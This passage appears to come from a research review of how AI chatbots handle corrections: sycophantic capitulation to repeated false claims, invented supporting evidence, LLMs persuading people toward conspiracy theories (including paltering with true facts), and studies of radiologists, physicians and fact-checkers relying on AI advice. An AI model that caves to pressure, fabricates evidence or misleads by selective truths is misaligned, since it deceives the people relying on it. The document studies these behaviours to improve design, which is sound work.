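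Every model sometimes agreed with a false statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 0.08% of turns and GPT-3.5 on 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at the start, but by the fiftieth repetition it was affirming 18 of them. Some models alternated between rejecting and accepting the same statement. Testing each statement only once would miss most of this.

In another part of the study, the researchers argued with increasing force instead of repeating themselves, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with falsehoods on 22.2% of turns. That figure is doubtful because many of the replies were sarcastic and the people scoring them often disagreed about how to interpret them. Kelley's *Study*, the university's own account, adds that all seven models agreed with falsehoods more readily on obscure topics. Users are also least able to notice the errors on those topics.

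All these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, and few real users would repeat themselves 50 times. But models can give in much sooner. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that three of OpenAI's older models complied with all 50 requests to write misinformation about common drugs, although they could match the drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly and so had the information to see that the requests made no sense. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. A designer could easily include a similar sentence in the AI's instructions.

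A model that gives in to a user's false claim may also invent evidence for it. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes tests there in which researchers nudged chatbots towards false claims about films. When a chatbot made up a reference to Hitler in a film, it often surrounded the invented scene with accurate history, which made the scene more convincing. In an article for Stuff (2026) on what appears to be the same study, one of the researchers ranks Claude as the most resistant to this nudging, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

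An AI that never backs down would be just as bad, because some of its corrections are wrong. Suppose again that it makes 60 right corrections and 20 wrong ones, and that the user objects to all of them. If the AI withdraws 30% of each kind, 75% of both the withdrawn and the kept corrections are right, so a withdrawal shouldn't change the user's view of whether the correction was right. Most users would probably take it as an admission that they had been right. If the AI instead withdraws 3 of the right corrections and 12 of the wrong ones, a withdrawn correction is right only 20% of the time and a kept one is right 88% of the time.

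In the Arizona study, four of the models corrected all their earlier false answers when the researchers showed them those answers in a new conversation, though some models had made few errors to correct. This suggests a possible check for when a user objects without offering evidence. The software could ask the AI the original question again in a new conversation that leaves out the objection. If the AI changes its answer only when the user is pushing, the pressure probably caused the change.

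### Admitting a mistake

Some wrong corrections will still reach users. People who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it outperformed them. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested who should tell users when a chatbot has been wrong.

In one study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. The correction later came from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry that played an expert, or from a webpage. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

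| Who corrected the error | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| A webpage | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Whether the correction came from Drew or Dr. Kerry had no detectable effect on how far belief fell, but people trusted Drew more when Drew had owned up. Their comments suggest why. People who heard the correction from Drew often called the admission honest, while one person who heard it from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

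The experiment was small, and its statistics imply that only 102 of the 120 people were in the main analysis. With about 34 people in each group, the true difference in belief change between Drew and Dr. Kerry could be as large as a point in Dr. Kerry's favour, so the study doesn't show that the methods work equally well. Self-correction's advantage in trust is also imprecise, at between 0.2 and 1.4 points over either alternative. Self-correction left Drew with more credibility than the alternatives did, but people rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to a Drew that made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether it preserved all of Drew's earlier credibility.

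Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when the correction came from Drew. They recommend building rapport before a correction is needed. That seems premature, since the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.38) and came from about 33 people. It would be risky even if the correlation held up, because Drew made its false claim in the same friendly conversation, and a bond that makes people accept a chatbot's right corrections could also make them accept its wrong ones.

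Some people took Drew's correction as proof that it learns from mistakes, but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. An admission is a good reason to trust an AI only if the AI or its operators actually look for errors and fix them. Otherwise a company could earn trust by having its chatbot admit a trivial error now and then. Even sincere admissions may work less well when repeated. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises never fully restored trust after repeated failures, while evidence that the system had improved did more to restore it.

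### Choosing the words

No single experiment has tested the whole of the following procedure, but most of its steps follow from the results above.

1. Collect a few hundred corrections that the AI has made on the subject, and have someone establish independently which were right. Sort them by the AI's confidence and work out the share right at each level. With 100 corrections at a level, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Use computed probabilities if they are available, because Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found them more accurate than the confidence a model states when asked.
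2. Find out how users read each phrase before using it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had LLMs write the same answer at five levels, from high confidence to refusing to answer, and then had people annotate the sentences. A designer can do this with 50 users and pick the phrase that they read as 80% for corrections that are right 80% of the time.
3. Set a level below which the AI says it doesn't know. If a wrong correction does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI should correct people only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.
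4. Attach the doubt to the part that is doubtful, and say how to settle it. For example, "This loop skips the last customer in the file. I'm less sure whether that's deliberate, so ask whoever wrote it."
5. Test how the AI responds to objections. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, do this with simple follow-up prompts, recording how often the answer changes and what happens to accuracy. The AI should change its answer for new evidence and not for repetition.
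6. When the AI has been wrong, have it say so in the same conversation. If a person found the error, it should say that too.
7. Measure everything again when the model changes.

For the spinach claim, the admission in step 6 might read:

> I told you earlier that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. That was wrong, and a dietitian who reviews these answers pointed it out. Spinach contains iron, but your body absorbs only a small part of it. If you planned meals around what I said, they may give you less iron than you expect.

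## When the correction itself is false

An AI can admit a mistake only after someone notices it, and until then the people it corrects have to spot it themselves. There is some reason to hope they can, because evidence seems to be what changes minds, and true claims usually have better evidence. But people can rarely check a claim during a conversation, and an LLM can write an invented statistic as fluently as a real one.

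### Arguing both sides of the same theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, on whether the truth has an advantage. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An LLM was then randomly assigned to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. The researchers chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare the effects of arguing for and against a theory.

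An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the AI that argued for a theory was usually wrong.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove its safeguards and told it could invent evidence. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 1.0 point in favour of debunking to 4.0 in favour of promotion).

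The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, but the safeguards made almost no difference. The model still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points.

Neither experiment had a control group. If ratings would have drifted down by 2 points anyway, the true effects in the first experiment would be 15.6 points for promotion and 10.1 for debunking. But people started near the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean should be small. A bigger limitation is that all the participants were undecided, so the results don't show that an AI could persuade a firm sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory.

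### Why the largest changes favoured the truth

Although the averages were similar, 16% of people in the first experiment's debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. Many people who heard that case were persuaded that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

The scale may explain part of this gap, because someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points and someone who starts below 40 can't fall that far. If the starting ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of people were too high to rise by 40 points and about a tenth were too low to fall by 40. Among people with enough room, the shares would be about 18% for debunking and 10% for promotion, so some of the gap would remain.

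The rest may come from the quality of the evidence. If someone suspects a theory is true because of one odd detail, an ordinary explanation of that detail can leave them with no reason to believe it. But a suggestive fact in the theory's favour usually leaves other explanations open. Costello and colleagues think the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, but they didn't test why.

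### Why people preferred the misleading AI

People in the first experiment said the AI that argued for the theory told them more that they hadn't heard before (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI). They also rated its arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. They did not see it as more biased. Their trust in generative AI rose after either conversation, but it rose more after the misleading one. The second experiment found much the same, though the difference in trust was only marginal. (For all four experiments combined, the paper gives the higher ratings to the misleading AI in one place and to the debunking AI in another.)

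People had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI encouraged a suspicion they already had, while the debunking AI challenged it. This resembles the sycophancy experiments, where people also thought better of an AI that agreed with them. The misleading AI had the further advantage that its made-up evidence was new to everyone.

In all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further toward the AI's position, whether its correction was right or wrong. Frequent users of AI moved less, while political views and age made no reliable difference.

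### Telling the AI to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the AI to invent evidence. They told the standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The table compares the three GPT-4o experiments. An automated fact-checker with web access rated the claims that supported the AI's side, about 12 or 13 per conversation.

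| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, could invent evidence | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, could invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

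The instruction cut the misleading AI's effect by about two thirds. The effect of debunking barely changed, because the AI could already argue against false theories without making many false claims.

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI was asked to argue for the theory but didn't try to, which happened 14.8% of the time. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the AI often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the others, belief must have risen by about 8 points to produce the overall average of 4.6. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction and the AI's change of sides for the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute more of the reduction to the change of sides.

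The researchers recruited a separate sample for each experiment, and people in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. That could affect the comparison, but debunking worked about equally well in all three samples, which suggests that the participants were similarly easy to persuade.

Including this instruction is an easy precaution for anyone who runs an honest service, but it won't stop someone who wants to mislead people, because they can leave it out.

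### How true statements can mislead

Even with the instruction, the AI still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Lies don't seem to have been necessary in the other experiments either. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI's arguments for the theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, an AI could say that NASA lost the original tapes of the first Moon walk and probably erased them, that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and that nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. All of this is true, but the AI would be leaving out that recordings of the television broadcast survive and that scientists in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

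The odds rule shows how much damage this can do. Suppose there are ten independent facts about a theory. Two of them are twice as likely if the theory is true, and the other eight are twice as likely if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten should multiply their odds by

$$2^2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

which takes them to about 1.5%. If they hear only the two favourable facts and think these are typical, they will multiply their odds by 4 and end at 80%. A fact-checker who examined each statement would find nothing wrong.

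Leaving out facts is only one way to mislead people. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how LLMs distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on older research in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affected people's conclusions. To catch such distortions, a fact-checker has to ask what a well-informed opponent would add.

### Four more capable models

The fourth experiment had 1,272 participants and used four of the most capable models available at the time. The researchers kept each company's default safeguards but told the models that they could invent evidence.

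| Model | How often it argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to | Change in belief when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 openly refused in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. The other three models were also good at debunking. Belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini.

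Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, but Claude raised belief at least as much. This is further evidence that an AI can mislead people without lying a lot. All three had larger effects than GPT-4o, perhaps partly because their conversations were much longer.

These results may not describe current models. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro during the experiment, and all four companies have since released newer models. GPT-5.2 shows that a powerful model can resist instructions to mislead. The other companies' models didn't, but newer models from any of the four may behave differently. Designers can test the model they plan to use by telling it to defend a hundred false claims and counting how often it does.

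### Correcting what the AI caused

To avoid leaving people misled, the researchers showed everyone who had heard the case for a theory a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information. These participants then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and rebutted each false claim.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

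So people don't cling to a false belief just because an AI argued them into it. But conditions for the correction were close to ideal. It came within minutes, the corrector knew exactly which claims to rebut, and people had just read that the first AI might have deceived them. It's also unclear how much of the fall came from that notice and how much from the rebuttal. Outside an experiment, nobody may find out that the first AI was wrong, or they may find out only after the person it misled has repeated the claim to others.

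### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

Promotion had much less effect than debunking. The share willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 points after talking to Claude and by 8.5 after talking to Grok, but both increases could be due to chance. Gemini made no detectable difference, and GPT-5.2 lowered the share by 20.8 points. Among conversations in which the model argued as instructed, debunking still affected posts about three times as much as promotion did.

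People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they suspect privately, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking had a bigger effect on posts even among people whose belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction. If people behave this way on real social media, an AI that misleads its users privately may not spread the false belief as far as the changes in belief suggest. But the posts were imaginary, and people may not like to admit they would share a conspiracy theory.

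### Learning that an AI is always wrong

Most people use the same chatbot many times, so they might learn to ignore one that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. People answered on their own and then discussed five of the questions with an LLM. In the earlier conversations, the LLM had always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

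People learned which AI to trust only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With those answers, they followed the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without them, they followed the AI that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time.

Arguing for the truth helped the AI only when people were already very confident in their own answer. The choice of questions may have hidden some of the truth's advantage, because the researchers wanted questions that people find hard, and on these the wrong answer often seems more natural. In a trial run, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

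An earlier experiment suggests that people can notice some bad arguments. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people judged headlines or trivia before and after an AI called each one true or false. Wrong verdicts were more convincing with explanations than without, and these deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. But people were less convinced by explanations that didn't logically support the verdict.

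One of the paper's examples is wrong. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and counts an AI's explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so it was correct to believe the AI. One bad item wouldn't overturn the result, but studies of false corrections also depend on someone having checked the facts.

### More persuasive and less accurate

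In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a large study of British political issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained AI to be persuasive, which none of these experiments did. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the study's 19 LLMs. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the methods that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

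| Method | Gain in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 | Down 2.2 percentage points |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Down 12.5 percentage points |

Instructing the AI to focus on facts gained 2.3 points on average across the experiments, but the effect on accuracy varied between models. The researchers also trained a separate model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The AI wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one this model scored highest. This process neither rewards nor penalises false claims.

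Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive features would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average AI in their experiments made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined AI would therefore make about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 for the average AI.

The false claims don't seem to have made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, an AI that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims.

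The subject matter may explain why this seems to conflict with the experiment in which an accuracy instruction made an AI much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Most political issues have good true arguments on both sides, so an AI can stick to them and remain almost as persuasive, but a false conspiracy theory has far fewer true arguments in its favour.

### Errors that nobody intended

A chatbot can also give a false correction without anyone intending to mislead. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) described a test of seven AI services in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

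On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. McQue (2026) covered the findings for the US public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website.

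In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones. Someone who knew the right date but believed this correction could have missed the chance to vote. In a separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could seriously mislead voters. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

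Chatbots can be inaccurate about voting rules and still be useful against propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three quarters of the time.

Telling a chatbot to use only accurate claims wouldn't reliably prevent errors about election deadlines. The instruction works only when the model can tell true claims from false ones, and an outdated deadline looks like any other date. It would be better to have the chatbot look up the election office's current page and link to it, so the voter can check the date.

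### What acceptance can tell a designer

These results make acceptance a poor measure of whether an AI's corrections are good. In the first two conspiracy experiments, a designer who looked only at how much people's beliefs changed couldn't have told the AI that promoted false theories from the one that argued against them. Acceptance shows that people found an argument convincing, whether or not it was true. Likewise, persuading a reviewer that a program has a bug doesn't show that the bug exists.

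Training the AI to get its corrections accepted would make the problem worse, because it would reward the kind of persuasiveness that came with more errors in the political experiments. Instead, the designer needs someone to check a random sample of accepted and rejected corrections without relying on the AI's own account. That person should establish which corrections were right and look for important facts the AI left out of each one.

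## Helping reviewers take right corrections and refuse wrong ones

An AI system might correct a radiologist's reading of a scan or a content rater's judgment that a sentence is accurate. Unlike someone arguing about the Moon landings, these reviewers have to make a decision, and researchers usually know which decision was right. Researchers can then count the right corrections that reviewers accepted and the wrong ones they refused.

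### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better at the task, but when the person was better, the two together usually did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a study that used the same design for different tasks.

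| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Some researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right when it disagrees with them.

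Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors in the data. But the pattern matches the 2024 analysis, which shares hardly any studies with this one.

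### What professionals do when an AI disagrees

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

| First answers | Cases | What the physicians did |
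|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | Accepted the correction in 110 (64%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | Kept their answer in 31 (65%) |

The physicians rejected about a third of the right corrections and accepted about a third of the wrong ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored about 5 points higher by copying it. As with the reviewer of 200 programs, rejecting right corrections caused more errors (61) than accepting wrong ones (17).

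Radiologists have made the same mistake. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to the report, the AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average because they gave those predictions too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the radiologists in this experiment also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgments.

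In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after their hospitals introduced an AI. The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

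The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. We can't tell which from the records, because they mostly show whether radiologists agreed with the AI rather than who was right. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unless their patients differ a lot, these radiologists can't all be relying on the AI appropriately.

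### Answering before seeing the AI's view

A reviewer who answers first has an opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. They may also become attached to it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians worked through difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after consulting it, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the orders could easily be chance, but the physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

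The AI scored 87% alone (the paper's abstract gives 90%), so anything that made physicians slower to accept its suggestions was likely to lower their accuracy. The trial did not test an AI that is often wrong, which is the case where answering first should help most.

Other research suggests that advice has less influence once people have formed a view. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when shown before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion.

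Answering first therefore probably protects people from wrong corrections partly by making them less receptive to all corrections. First answers are also needed to measure reliance, though, so a company that can't spare the time to collect them in every case could ask for them in a random tenth.

The software should also hide the reviewer's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may repeat the reviewer's mistake, and the reviewer will then take the agreement as confirmation.

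### A verdict, an explanation or only the evidence

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

| What the radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
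| Five diagnoses, likeliest first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was right as well as its diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the AI's errors. It did much better than the list, which may have made people forget that the answer could be something else. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The AI was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. (That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, as they point out.)

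Citations can help and mislead the same people. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer.

| | Physician found a supporting source | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right corrections | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Refused wrong corrections | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had answered correctly gave up their answer. The numbers are small, and the study did not assign sources at random, so some physicians may have seen support in a source because CORA had already persuaded them.

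#### Google DeepMind's experiment with fact-checkers

The best test of showing evidence without a conclusion is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an AI that checks sentences written by Google's LLM Gemini. It splits each sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. To estimate its confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it reached the same verdict.

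They were most interested in the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. Paid online raters, about 72 per group, judged these sentences with no help or with one of nine kinds of help. The table gives the raters' accuracy for the main versions.

| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
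| Search results | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

Only the quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. The no-help figures in the table imply about 67%, so the gain may have been closer to 6 points. Showing the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but the losses when it was wrong cancelled this out. A verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. A bare verdict may have had the same effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

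Quotations did no harm even when the AI that chose them had reached the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may often have found useful evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

Checking a quotation is also easy. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it. A two-sentence quotation usually meets that condition, but a long chain of reasoning about a scan may not.

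Evidence may help people less once they have seen the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Searching made people more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. They may have looked mainly for evidence that supported the answers, which is harder for raters who haven't seen a verdict. A designer could therefore show reviewers the quotations first and reveal the AI's verdict only after they have answered, though neither study tested this.

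### Making reviewers stop and think

Some designs force people to think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for it or write down why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

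These designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three kinds of forced reflection all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people time but not the knowledge to recognise a mistake, so it should help a radiologist who would spot the error on a second look more than a rater who has no way of checking.

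The time this adds depends on how often the software interrupts the reviewer. A 30-second pause on each of 200 cases takes 100 minutes, but pausing only on 20 disagreements takes 10 minutes. The software should ask for a reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the correction. If only accepting took extra work, reviewers would have an incentive to reject right corrections too.

### Speaking on every case or only some

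The DeepMind researchers also tested whether to involve people in every case. They used the AI's verdict for the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and had people judge the other 280. This works only if the AI's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, as it was here.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
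| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 with the help of quotations | 91.3% |

This is one of the few cases where people and an AI clearly did better together than either did alone. People did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it found hardest. The quotations may not account for all of the last 2 points, because those raters came later and some had more practice. In a further round, people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

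*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives a similar rule mathematically. It recommends hiding the AI's view when the AI is too weak, showing it when the person and the AI can help each other, and letting the AI decide when it is strong enough.

The results from Jain and colleagues give a rough idea of where the last boundary lies. Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning did about as well overall as raters without help, so they must have been right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong. If the raters' accuracy in each situation stayed the same, a more accurate AI would change the results like this:

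| AI's accuracy | AI alone | Rater sees quotations | Rater sees verdict and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 82% |

On these figures, showing the verdict is better than showing only quotations once the AI is right more than about three quarters of the time. But by then the AI would do about as well without the rater. The verdict is therefore most useful where the AI is accurate but the law or the organisation still requires a person to decide, as in much of medicine. (Raters would probably also do better on sentences that the AI finds easy, which the table ignores.)

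In medicine, software can instead alert clinicians only when its assessment differs from theirs in an important way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied such a system in Germany. A radiologist reads the mammogram first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the AI rates the scan as highly suspicious, the software marks the area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

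Radiologists read the scans of 260,739 women with this software, and the alert appeared 2,233 times, in fewer than 1% of cases. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they did not call more women back for further tests.

Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. The software also labelled more than half of the scans as normal, which may have affected the results. The acceptance figures don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

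Rajpurkar proposes going further by letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and showing its output on the rest only when the clinician is unsure. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, advice from an uncertain AI made them less accurate.

### Feedback and practice

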